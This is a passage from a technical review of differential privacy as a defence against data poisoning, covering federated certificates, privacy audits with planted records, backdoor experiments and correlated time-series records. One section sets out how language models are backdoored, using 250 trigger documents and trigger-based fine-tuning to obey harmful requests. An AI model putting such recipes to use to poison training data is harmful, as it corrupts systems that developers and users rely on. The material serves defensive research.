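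$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

Take the MNIST setting above, which has 200 users, ε = 0.6298 and δ = 0.0029. If every trained model is completely confident about an image, then F_A = 1 and F_B = 0, and

$$K=\frac{1}{1.26}\ln\frac{0.877+0.0029}{0.0029}\approx4.5.$$

The certificate therefore covers four users. With averages of 0.97 and 0.03, K is 2.7 and the certificate covers two.

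With δ = 0, K would be infinite for the first image, so the limit of 4.5 is due entirely to δ. This δ is more than half of 1/N, which is much larger than usually recommended.

The provider has to estimate F_A and F_B from a limited number of trained models, so K has to be lowered to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 models and 99% confidence, Xie and colleagues' correction shifts each average by 0.048, which reduces K for the first image from 4.5 to 2.3. The noise is also calibrated to adding or removing one user, so taking over an honest user's account counts as two changes. A K of 4.5 therefore covers only two takeovers, even before the sampling correction.

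The second certificate is the lower bound on the attacker's expected cost from the private regressions, with k now counting users instead of examples. Xie and colleagues add an upper bound by exchanging the clean and poisoned data sets. For an MNIST model with ε = 0.43, the lower bound does not rule out two users halving the cost. With 13 or more users, the lower bound is zero, however high the cost was on clean data.

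### Why more noise can lower the certified number

In the formula for K, a smaller ε increases K if F_A and F_B stay the same, but the extra noise changes them by making the models less accurate and less confident. The table uses Xie and colleagues' accuracies for MNIST. The fourth column gives K for an image whose average confidence equals the clean accuracy, and the last gives K for an image on which all models are completely confident.

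| Noise σ | ε | Clean accuracy | K, typical confidence | K, full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

From the bottom row of the table upward, accuracy at first hardly falls and K rises. Above σ = 1.8, the loss of confidence outweighs the smaller ε. Xie and colleagues also found the best result at ε = 0.63, with a largest certified number of about 4. Elsewhere they report about 5 at an ε of roughly 0.4. The formula allows both numbers, but the paper is inconsistent about where the maximum lies.

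In the experiments, the bound on the attacker's cost always improved with stronger privacy. But this certificate can hold even when the model is wrong.

### Certified and observed robustness

The main experiments trained binary classifiers to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and positive from negative tweets. The user-level privacy experiments had 200 users for each image task and 805 for the tweet task. Training lasted only one to three rounds in the tests of certified predictions.

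On CIFAR-10, the model tolerated the most attackers at ε = 0.15, where it was about 64% accurate, compared with 82% without privacy. On the tweets, the best ε was 0.22, where accuracy was at most about 55%, compared with 64% without privacy. So the settings that tolerate the most attackers produce models not much better than guessing. The certified number of attackers also fell when users' data differed more, because the shared model was then less accurate and less confident.

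Xie and colleagues ran backdoor and label-flipping attacks, in some cases multiplying the malicious updates by up to 100. They also ran optimized attacks, which search directly for the most damaging update. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.32, where the private method averages 100 models. Each observed accuracy is the lowest under one backdoor attack, one label-flipping attack and two optimized attacks.

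| Malicious users out of 200 | Certified accuracy | Observed, private training | Observed, plain FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5% | 85.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 83.4% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 82.4% | 51.2% |

Without an attack, the private method reached 85.2% accuracy. Ten attackers lowered this by about three percentage points, but the certificate no longer guaranteed any accuracy once there were five. Even with two attackers, the certified accuracy was below the 50% that a constant answer would guarantee. As with the regressions, it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from weak attacks and how much from a loose proof. The lower bound on attack cost was close to the observed value when there were few attackers or when they poisoned all of their local data.

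Some defenses without a certificate did about as well. Taking the median of the updates for each weight, instead of their average, kept accuracy at 87.6% against a backdoor attack by ten users, but only at 80.9% against the strongest optimized attack. Xie and colleagues suggest combining such rules with private training and argue that the certificate would still hold by post-processing. That is true only if the server applies the rule after adding the noise. A rule that selects or reweights the raw updates acts before the noise is added, and its result can be more sensitive to one user than an average is. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, identify this sensitivity as the main obstacle to combining robust rules with differential privacy.

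They also prove a limit for every algorithm with user-level privacy. If f of n users are malicious, then in the worst case the squared length of the gradient at the final model, a measure of how far training is from finished, is at least on the order of

$$\frac fn\,G^2,$$

plus a term for privacy. G² measures how much the honest users' gradients differ from one another. The privacy term shrinks as more users join, but the term above doesn't if the malicious share stays the same. Their privacy definition also allows malicious users to react to every published model. It compares runs that differ in one honest user's data, so it protects that user's privacy but does not by itself limit what the attackers can do to the model.

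### Voting among groups of users

Partition voting can also divide users, rather than examples, into groups. The server assigns each user to a group by hashing the user's identifier, so one malicious user can corrupt only one group's vote.

Random grouping can work poorly when users hold very different data, for instance when some have only pictures of cats and others only pictures of trucks. Nakada and colleagues use each user's first update to estimate what kind of data that user has, then mix the kinds within every group. In their experiments, this certified robustness to nearly twice as many malicious users as random grouping did.

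But the grouping now depends on what users send, so a malicious first update could move honest users into different groups and affect several models. Nakada and colleagues do not account for this, because they compute their certificate from runs with only honest users and count one corrupted group per attacker. Grouping users by hashed identifiers avoids the problem.

### A user who controls many examples

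At an ε of about 0.4 on MNIST, Xie and colleagues could certify robustness to about 12 altered examples with example-level privacy and about 5 malicious users with user-level privacy. They equate the five users with roughly 1,250 poisoned examples. If 200 users share MNIST's 12,665 training images of zeros and ones equally, five users hold closer to 320 examples, which is still far more than 12. The user-level certificate would still cover five users if each held a million examples, because the server clips each user's whole update.

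The certificate for 12 examples covers a malicious user only if they alter at most 12 of their examples and their phone clips and adds noise as required. The example-level experiments had only ten users, so each held about 1,270 images. Covering all of one user's images at ε = 0.4 gives kε of about 500, which makes the group privacy bound useless. A user-level ε is also valid for single examples, because changing one example changes only one user's data.

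Example-level privacy can still be the better choice for a few hospitals that train a model together. If the hospitals are honest but some patient records may be forged, the guarantee should count forged records, and clipping each hospital's whole update might reduce accuracy too much. However, Xiang and colleagues warn that records within a specialized hospital are often correlated, so noise calibrated to one record may not hide what they have in common.

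The mail provider, by contrast, has many users, and an attacker can easily register more. Covering the spammer's forty accounts requires a user-level certificate with k = 40, about eight times the largest value that Xie and colleagues report.

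## Poisoning attacks on privately trained networks and language models

Even without a certificate for forty malicious accounts, the mail provider can try such an attack on its own private training runs. The results also test the privacy claim, because the measured effect of the planted records on training gives a lower bound on the true ε.

### Measuring ε with planted records

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned this into a method. The auditor takes a clean data set D, replaces k of its records with poisoned ones to get D̃, and picks a test that flags a trained model as poisoned or not. Let p_D and p_D̃ be the probabilities that the test flags a model trained on each set. By post-processing, the privacy guarantee covers the result of any such test. When δ = 0, group privacy gives p_D̃ ≤ e^(kε) p_D, and solving for ε gives

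$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac1k\ln\frac{p_{\tilde D}}{p_D}.$$

The audit therefore runs in the opposite direction from a certificate: it measures the effect of k records and works back to ε.

To estimate the two probabilities, Jagielski and colleagues train 500 models on each data set. Suppose k = 2 and the test flags 450 of the poisoned models and 50 of the clean ones. The formula gives ln(9)/2, or 1.1. Using the lower end of the confidence interval for the poisoned share and the upper end for the clean share reduces this to about 0.9, a lower bound on ε that holds with 99% confidence. The number of training runs also limits the bound, so even a test that makes no errors in 1,000 runs cannot show an ε above 4.54/k.

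For δ above zero, write x = e^ε and multiply out the full group privacy bound:

$$p_D\,x^{k+1}-(p_D-\delta)\,x^k-p_{\tilde D}\,x+(p_{\tilde D}-\delta)\ge0.$$

The logarithm of the largest root is the lower bound on ε. For k = 1 it reduces to ln((p_D̃ − δ)/p_D).

The ε that an attack can demonstrate depends heavily on which records are planted. An ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of an image plus a wrong label, works by producing large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the ε measured with this attack never exceeded 0.11, even with the noise switched off, which makes the proven ε infinite.

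Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack, ClipBKD, that does not depend on large gradients. It finds the direction in which the training images vary least and adds k copies of a point in that direction, labelled with the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Gradients from the clean images vary little in that direction, so even a small, consistent effect from the poisoned points is noticeable. The table shows the best results over k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a two-layer network trained on two classes of Fashion-MNIST with a clipping length of 1.

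| Proven ε | Measured ε, same starting weights each run | Measured ε, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| Infinite (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

With fixed starting weights, the best measured values came within a factor of 4.2 to 7.7 of the proven ones. Random starting weights hide much of the effect, but the privacy proof doesn't account for this randomness because it has to hold for every starting point.

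### Later audits

Since then auditors have closed most of this gap. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) used what is known about DP-SGD's noise, instead of treating the learner as an unknown mechanism, to get tight estimates on ordinary data sets from few training runs. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited models without looking at their trained weights, though they chose worst-case starting weights. For a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training records, and 6.48 and 4.96 with the full data sets.

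By August 2026, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) had described audits that came within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings. These include settings where the attacker directly writes the gradient of a planted record, and settings where the attacker can only plant an ordinary image and sees only the final model.

Better accounting is therefore unlikely to give poisoning certificates a much smaller ε for standard DP-SGD, because one well-chosen record can have nearly the effect that the proof allows. But these audits mostly plant a single record, so they do not show that k records can have an effect close to e^(kε). They also count an attack as successful if it makes any detectable difference, so a model that has merely memorized the planted record fails the audit even if it classifies everyone's mail correctly.

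Modi and colleagues also built a version of DP-SGD whose measured ε in audits is close to zero. During training, it scores each record and drops the most suspicious ones. A record's score may depend on other records only through the privately trained model, so two data sets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering, and the proven ε stays the same. A filter based on averages over the whole data set could let one record decide which others stay. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered method is much more private than its proof shows or existing audits miss some of the privacy loss. A provider cannot base a certificate on the measured ε, because a stronger attack could raise it.

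### What clipping does without noise

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise, and ε is finite only with the noise. Clipping alone can still weaken an attack. In a batch of 100 records, a poisoned record whose gradient is 50 times as long as each of the others contributes a third of the total gradient length. Clipping it to the length of the others reduces its share to 1%.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, noticed that poisoned records tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. They used DP-SGD as a convenient way to reduce both differences, and varied its clipping length and noise separately. Most of their experiments used a targeted attack on a model that the provider updates with new data. The attacker slightly alters correctly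 labelled records so that the updated model misclassifies one chosen test record.

The table shows success rates for a logistic regression on shopping records (Purchase-100) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The noise figures are multiples of the clipping length, and the last column gives the share of the model's original accuracy lost because of the defense.

| Model and attack | Defense | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
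|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, one poisoned record | None | 46.6% | – |
| Purchases, one poisoned record | Clipping at 0.1 | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| Purchases, one poisoned record | Clipping at 4, noise 0.01 | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, one poisoned record | None | 50.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, one poisoned record | Clipping at 0.1 | 21.0% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, one poisoned record | Clipping, noise 0.4 | 21.2% | 15% |
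| Purchases, several poisoned records | Clipping at 0.1 | Over 94% | 1% |
| Purchases, several poisoned records | Clipping at 4, noise 0.4 | 7.1% | 75% |

On the shopping data, clipping provides most of the protection against a single poisoned record. The attack fails nine times out of ten even when the noise is 1% of the clipping length, which is far too little for a useful ε. An attacker who can add more records gets around clipping easily. Lowering the clipping length from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned records needed only from 1.1 to 5.4. Noise did stop this attack, but at a noise multiplier that left the model nearly useless.

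Clipping can also make an attack more damaging. Hong and colleagues tested an attack on overall accuracy that adds thousands of copies of a few extreme points. When the poisoned records equaled 40% of the clean data, an ordinary logistic regression lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and one with a clipping length of 2 lost 21.7%. Against the same number of random label flips, clipping at 4 reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise did not reduce it further.

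None of these attackers adapted to clipping. The ClipBKD attack does, and its poisoned models were distinguishable from clean ones in every run with clipping on, noise off and fixed starting weights. So the protection Hong and colleagues measured depends on the attacker using records with unusually large gradients.

### Backdoors stopped where the certificate is empty

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested complete differentially private learning algorithms at stated values of ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for DP-SGD. They picked two classes at random, put a 4 × 4 patch on some training images of the first class and relabelled those images as the second. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 2,500 images, half of the first class, and retrained only the last layers of a pretrained network. With ordinary training, the model reached 91.2% accuracy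 and assigned 98.1% of patched test images to the second class.

With 500 images poisoned (10% of the class), DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1% and reached 88.7% accuracy. A certificate for the same learner stops providing any guarantee long before 500 poisoned images. If clean training would misclassify 1% of patched images, the group-privacy bound rises to 55% with two altered records and exceeds 100% with three. Even for an outcome that never occurs in clean training, the bound exceeds 100% with seven or more.

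The experiment does not contradict the bound, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible 500 records, and a patch in the corner is only one choice. Group privacy is also loose for many records, as in the earlier example of a noisy average. In addition, ε does not depend on the clipping length. At a fixed noise multiplier, halving the clipping length halves the noise and leaves ε unchanged, but it may greatly change the effect of an attack. Hong and colleagues even found some protection where no privacy guarantee applied to the poisoned data. When they trained a model with weak noise on clean data and then updated it on poisoned data by ordinary training, a single poisoned record succeeded 16.7% of the time instead of 46.6%.

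It is less clear how much of the robustness comes from the noise itself. In Razmi and colleagues' tests, more noise generally lowered both the accuracy and the attack's success. But the clipping length, optimizer and learning rate also changed the results a lot, and with one low learning rate, strong noise and tight clipping, the backdoor survived better. They suspect that such a model is too impaired to learn the ordinary images but still picks up a striking, repeated patch. They cite a 2021 workshop paper by Jagielski and Oprea, which argued that differential privacy in itself is no defense against poisoning and that settings other than the noise may explain DP-SGD's robustness.

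Razmi and colleagues' best defense against the strong attack was PATE without noise. It trains 200 "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on labels for a "student" model. The student learned only from images on which the teachers largely agreed; the best setting for CIFAR-10 required 180 votes. This resembles partition voting, but the proof for partition voting does not cover the attack either. With 2,500 poisoned images, each teacher sees about ten, and the proof assumes that one is enough to control a model's vote.

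### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker does not need access to the training system. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be a very large number of documents for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

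They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) for the standard runs. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

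The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 250 documents, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger; a rise of 50 already indicates visibly broken text. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger, whether the attack succeeded depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

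These results support measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned records, as certificates do, rather than by their percentage of the training set. They also mean that a larger training set does not dilute the attack, at least over the range tested. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not train any of these models with differential privacy.

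### VaultGemma's guarantee against the same attack

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released with a privacy guarantee for its whole pretraining. Google trained it by DP-SGD on the 13-trillion-token data set of an earlier Google model. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table shows how generic group privacy bounds an outcome's probability after k sequences are changed, given its probability with clean data.

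| Changed sequences k | Outcome at 1% | Outcome at one in a million | Outcome that never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 0.0007% | 0.00000001% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.005% | 0.0000001% |
| 6 | No limit | 16% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | No limit | No limit | 0.8% |
| 12 | No limit | No limit | 46% |
| 13 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The last column contains only the additive term, δ(e^(2k) − 1)/(e² − 1), which is 0.46 at 12 sequences and 3.4 at 13, so the bound rules out nothing from 13 sequences on. The accounting compares a data set with one in which a single sequence contributes nothing to training. A replacement therefore counts as two changes, and 12 changes cover only six replacements.

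An attacker inserts documents, though, and the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens. Placed one after another, 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences; the figure is approximate because the models split text into tokens differently. Google's pipeline packs documents end to end, so a document of that length usually starts partway through a sequence and touches two or three. Scattered through the data, the 250 documents would touch about 660 sequences. The pipeline also samples some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. Twelve sequences may therefore correspond to four or five documents, or to less than one if the pipeline samples it seven times.

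A full privacy profile does better than this because it accounts for how rarely any one record enters a batch, as the backdoor certificates for DP-SGD do. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) outlines the calculation for groups of records, and *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) is devoted to it.

VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough estimate of how much poisoning could change the probability of an outcome. Each batch holds about 518,000 of some 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence is used in about four of the 100,000 training steps. With the published noise multiplier of 0.614, a Gaussian approximation then gives a shift of about 0.047 standard deviations per changed sequence. At that rate, a probability of 1% could rise to about 4% after 13 changes, 50% after 50 and 99% after 100. This estimate is much stronger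 than the generic bound, which no longer limits the probability of such an outcome at three changes, but it too stops being useful well before 410.

Better privacy accounting probably can't close the remaining gap. Suppose 410 poisoned sequences all pushed the weights in the same direction, each at the full clipping length. They would be used about 1,670 times in total during training, and the accumulated noise in that direction would have a standard deviation of about 194 clipping lengths. If every step counted equally, the push would be more than eight times the noise. The privacy proof has to cover this case, even though an attacker using real text could not choose gradients so freely.

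The VaultGemma paper tested for memorization, not poisoning. When prompted with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some. This is weak evidence about backdoors, because differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one sequence but still lets it learn patterns that many sequences share, such as a trigger that appears in 250 documents.

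The guarantee also reduces the model's ability. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of science texts written by the two models at 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Neither evaluation planted a trigger. A direct test would insert the 250 documents before private pretraining and compare the resulting model with one trained on the same text without differential privacy.

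## Correlated records: when one alteration changes many

One document inserted into VaultGemma's training text would change two or three training sequences, so the guarantee covers fewer documents than sequences. Records are also often correlated. Relatives share genes, users copy one another's posts, and consecutive sensor readings are nearly equal. This dependence can increase the number of records that one attack changes, but it does not invalidate the proof. Several papers state incorrectly that differential privacy assumes independent records, which, if true, would mean that few poisoning certificates apply to real data.

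### Editing a record after collection

The definition of differential privacy compares a learner's output on two fixed data sets. Suppose the mail provider's training set contains 1,000 copies of one newsletter, all labelled legitimate, and an intruder relabels one copy in the database, leaving the other 999 unchanged. The original and altered data sets differ in one record, so the limit for one changed record applies. The limit for k edited records also holds, because the group privacy proof does not depend on how probable the data are.

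Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement over independence to a confusion of correlation with causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Learning that Ada's record is positive tells an observer something about Byron's, but overwriting Ada's record with "positive" leaves Byron's unchanged.

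Suppose their records always match, and the survey publishes the number of positives plus Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Learning that Ada's record is positive instead of negative raises the expected count by 2, so the probability of a published value can change by a factor of e^(2ε). Overwriting only her record changes the count by 1, so the factor is at most e^ε.

Tschantz and colleagues write do(Dᵢ = d) for overwriting record i with the value d. Let P be the probability distribution of the other records, d₋ᵢ, and let O be the output. For δ = 0,

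$$\Pr[O=o\mid do(D_i=d)]=\sum_{d_{-i}}P(d_{-i})\Pr[M(d_{-i},d)=o]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\sum_{d_{-i}}P(d_{-i})\Pr[M(d_{-i},d')=o].$$

The sum on the right is Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]. Both sums have the same weights P(d₋ᵢ) because overwriting one record does not alter the others. If an observer instead learns the value of record i, the weights are P(d₋ᵢ | d) on the left and P(d₋ᵢ | d′) on the right. The proof then works only if the records are independent, which is the source of the supposed independence assumption.

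The inequality must hold for every possible population, including unrealistic ones. Tschantz and colleagues give an example with two records that can each be 0, 1 or 2. The algorithm returns 0 if both records are 2 and otherwise flips a fair coin. If the value 2 never occurs naturally, overwriting either record alone has no effect, but an attacker who overwrites both can force the output to be 0. Differential privacy rules out this algorithm because its guarantee covers all data sets, including those only an attacker would create.

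### What related records reveal

Correlation weakens privacy in the everyday sense of keeping a secret. Suppose an infection reaches either all ten members of Bob's household or none of them, and a hospital publishes its number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. An observer who knows every other patient's status and initially considers the two outcomes equally likely can become up to 73% confident that Bob was infected. Without Bob's record in the data set, the observer could still become up to 71% confident, so his own record contributes little to the risk.

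In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal describe an attack of this kind on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. They used friendships to infer users' locations from differentially private answers, and concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments below their post. He argued that differential privacy guarantees only that contributing a record will not cause a disclosure, and that this holds whether or not other people's records reveal the same secret. He also asked why the attack's measured leakage should be zero at ε = 0. Liu replied that it is above zero for an attacker who knows the friendships, since these reveal something on their own. Some of the measured leakage therefore does not come from the published answers.

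A stronger promise needs assumptions about the data. *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) summarizes a theorem that no method can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker already knows. Machanavajjhala and Daniel Kifer had published the theorem a year earlier in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. It concerns what an observer can infer, but a poisoning certificate needs only stability, meaning that a changed record has a limited effect on the output. The hospital's count is stable even though it may expose Bob.

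### Privacy definitions for correlated data

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own proposal is Pufferfish, a framework for writing privacy definitions that take correlation into account. The designer lists the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set of plausible data distributions θ. For every listed pair s and s′ and every θ, the algorithm must satisfy

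$$\Pr[M(D)\in S\mid s,\theta]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D)\in S\mid s',\theta].$$

For the hospital, s could be "Bob was infected", s′ "Bob was not infected", and θ a model of how infections spread. This inequality alone does not give a poisoning certificate, because it averages over data that θ could plausibly produce, and an attacker can submit data that no θ would produce.

Liu and colleagues proposed dependent differential privacy, which increases the noise to hide what related records reveal. The sensitivity for a record includes the sensitivity for each related record, multiplied by a dependence coefficient. If Bob's coefficient with each of nine relatives is 0.5, the sensitivity of a count rises from 1 to 5.5, and the noise scale for a target of ε = 0.1 rises from 10 to 55. That much noise also gives the count ordinary differential privacy at ε = 0.018, and therefore a poisoning certificate.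 But the provider could get the same certificate by choosing ε = 0.018 directly, without modelling any correlations. The method also handles only correlations between pairs, and it assumes that the provider knows the coefficients exactly, though overestimating them is safe.

A proposal for correlated data streams could even mislead someone looking for a certificate. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy*, protect the current readings of several streams by publishing a query on older readings with Laplace noise. They build on an earlier formula for a single stream. If the noise alone gives privacy level ε_C, the leakage about a reading t steps after the published one is

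$$\varepsilon(t)=\ln\left(1+\Delta(t)\,(e^{\varepsilon_C}-1)\right),$$

where Δ(t) measures how strongly readings t steps apart still depend on each other, from 0 to 1. With ε_C = 2 and Δ(t) = 0.1, the leakage about the current reading is only 0.49. An attacker who alters the old reading, however, can still change an outcome's probability by a factor of e², or 7.4. A certificate has to use 2, not 0.49.

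Some definitions permit less noise by assuming that the attacker is uncertain about the data. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) points out that earlier versions of these definitions have problems when the data are correlated, and proposes a criterion to prevent them. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, gives an extreme example for a definition that counts an algorithm as private if a simulator can imitate its output without seeing the protected record. If every record has a duplicate, the simulator can restore the missing record from its copy, so publishing the whole data set unchanged counts as private. This algorithm has no stability, because every alteration appears in the output.

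### Alterations that spread before collection

An attacker who changes the fact behind a record, rather than only the record itself, may change other records too. If a scientist could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both survey records might change, and Tschantz and colleagues calculate that this could affect the output by up to 2ε. They also discuss an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. If an attacker runs Bob's account, deleting it and its connections from the data does not undo the attack, because the friendship between Alice and Charlie remains.

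If each alteration can change at most m records, k alterations change at most km, and with δ = 0 the probability of an outcome grows by at most

$$e^{km\varepsilon}.$$

A record counts only if it changes, however strongly it is correlated with the altered record, and even a slight change counts in full.

Suppose the mail provider saves labelling work by copying each user's label to as many as 20 near-identical messages. One forged label then changes up to 21 records. Under the privacy guarantee with ε = 0.1, one forged label can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most 8.2%, and two can raise it to at most 67%. With three, the guarantee no longer limits the probability. The provider can reduce the number of records that one alteration changes, m, by copying each label to fewer messages or by keeping only one message from each group of duplicates. If it subtracts the average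 of the whole data set from every record before training, m is the size of the data set, unless it computes the average privately. When a learner's actions determine which data it collects next, one altered record can affect all the data it collects afterwards.

Alterations can overlap, so the count should include each changed record only once. Changing Ada's genes affects both her record and Byron's, while changing Byron's genes affects only one of them. An attacker who changes both people's genes alters two records, so the limit is 2ε. Adding the two effects separately would give 3ε because it counts one record twice.

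### One false reading in 32 windows

Time series are the clearest example of how one alteration can change many records. Suppose an electricity company trains a model to predict the next 8 hours of demand from the previous 24. It cuts each customer's hourly meter readings into 32-hour windows, starting a new window every hour. Each reading appears in 32 windows, except near the ends of the series.

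If the company treats each window as a record and trains with ε = 0.05 per window, changing one stored window multiplies an outcome's probability by at most 1.05. A customer who tampers with the meter for one hour changes 32 windows. By group privacy, ε for all 32 changes is 32 × 0.05 = 1.6, which raises the maximum factor to 4.95. If the guarantee includes a δ, it grows by a factor of 77.

| False readings from one meter | Windows changed | ε for the attack | Ceiling on a 1% outcome |
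|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.6 | 5.0% |
| 10 in a row | 41 | 2.05 | 7.8% |
| 60 in a row | 91 | 4.55 | 95% |
| 2, far apart | 64 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 3, far apart | 96 | 4.8 | none |

The ceilings assume δ = 0. A run of w false readings changes 32 + w − 1 windows, because neighboring readings share most of their windows. Readings at least 32 hours apart share none, so three of them change 96 windows and weaken the certificate more than sixty consecutive readings, which change 91.

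Certificates for single predictions shrink in the same way. With average confidences of 0.8 and 0.1, the simple test for pure privacy certifies a prediction against 20 changed windows at ε = 0.05. A single false reading changes 32 windows, so the certificate does not cover it. In partition voting, one false reading can corrupt up to 32 votes if each window is assigned to a partition separately. Putting all of a customer's windows in the same partition reduces this to one vote.

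The company could start a new window only every 32 hours, so that each reading appears in one window. This leaves about 1/32 as many windows. If training still takes as many steps with batches of the same size, each window enters 32 times as many batches, which raises its ε and offsets much of the gain from removing the overlap.

### How training selects the windows

The calculation above takes ε = 0.05 per window as given. Standard accounting for DP-SGD gets such values by assuming that training picks records at random from one unstructured collection. Forecasting software usually selects some of the series instead, then cuts one or more windows from each and splits every window into a context and a stretch to predict. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) calculates the privacy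 of this procedure directly.

Let ρ be the probability that a training step selects a particular series, and let r be the share of possible windows in that series that contain a particular reading. If each selected series contributes one window, the step uses that reading with probability ρr. An altered reading can replace one clipped gradient with another, which moves the gradient sum by at most two clipping lengths. The privacy of the step is therefore that of telling apart the distributions

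$$(1-\rho r)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+\rho r\,\mathcal N(2,\sigma^2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where σ is the noise in units of the clipping length. This result is exact, and an accountant can combine it over all steps.

One of their examples has 320 series and batches of 32, with each reading in a tenth of its series' possible windows. ρ and r are therefore both 0.1, and a step uses a given reading with probability 1%. With windows of 32 readings, each series has 320 possible windows, so a step uses a given window with probability 0.03%. Reporting the guarantee for a window as if it applied to a reading understates the exposure 32-fold. Assuming that every batch contains the altered reading overstates it 100-fold.

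Taking several windows from each selected series increases how far one altered reading can move the gradient sum. With four windows, the reading can affect all of them and move the sum by up to eight clipping lengths. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that one window per series gives the most privacy per pass when training goes through the series in a fixed order. In their numerical comparisons, one window also gave the most privacy over 100 steps with randomly selected series. Random selection gave more privacy than a fixed order after one pass and after ten.

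Even the value of 0.05 for a single window can be invalid if the sampler always loads neighboring windows together. The standard accountant relies on sampling to hide whether the altered window is in a batch, but the other windows in the batch may reveal it.

### Accuracy estimated from dependent data

Some certificates combine privacy with a claim about accuracy on clean data, and that claim may hold only if the records are independent. The bound for private mean estimation starts from β, the probability that the estimate misses its target when no data is corrupted.

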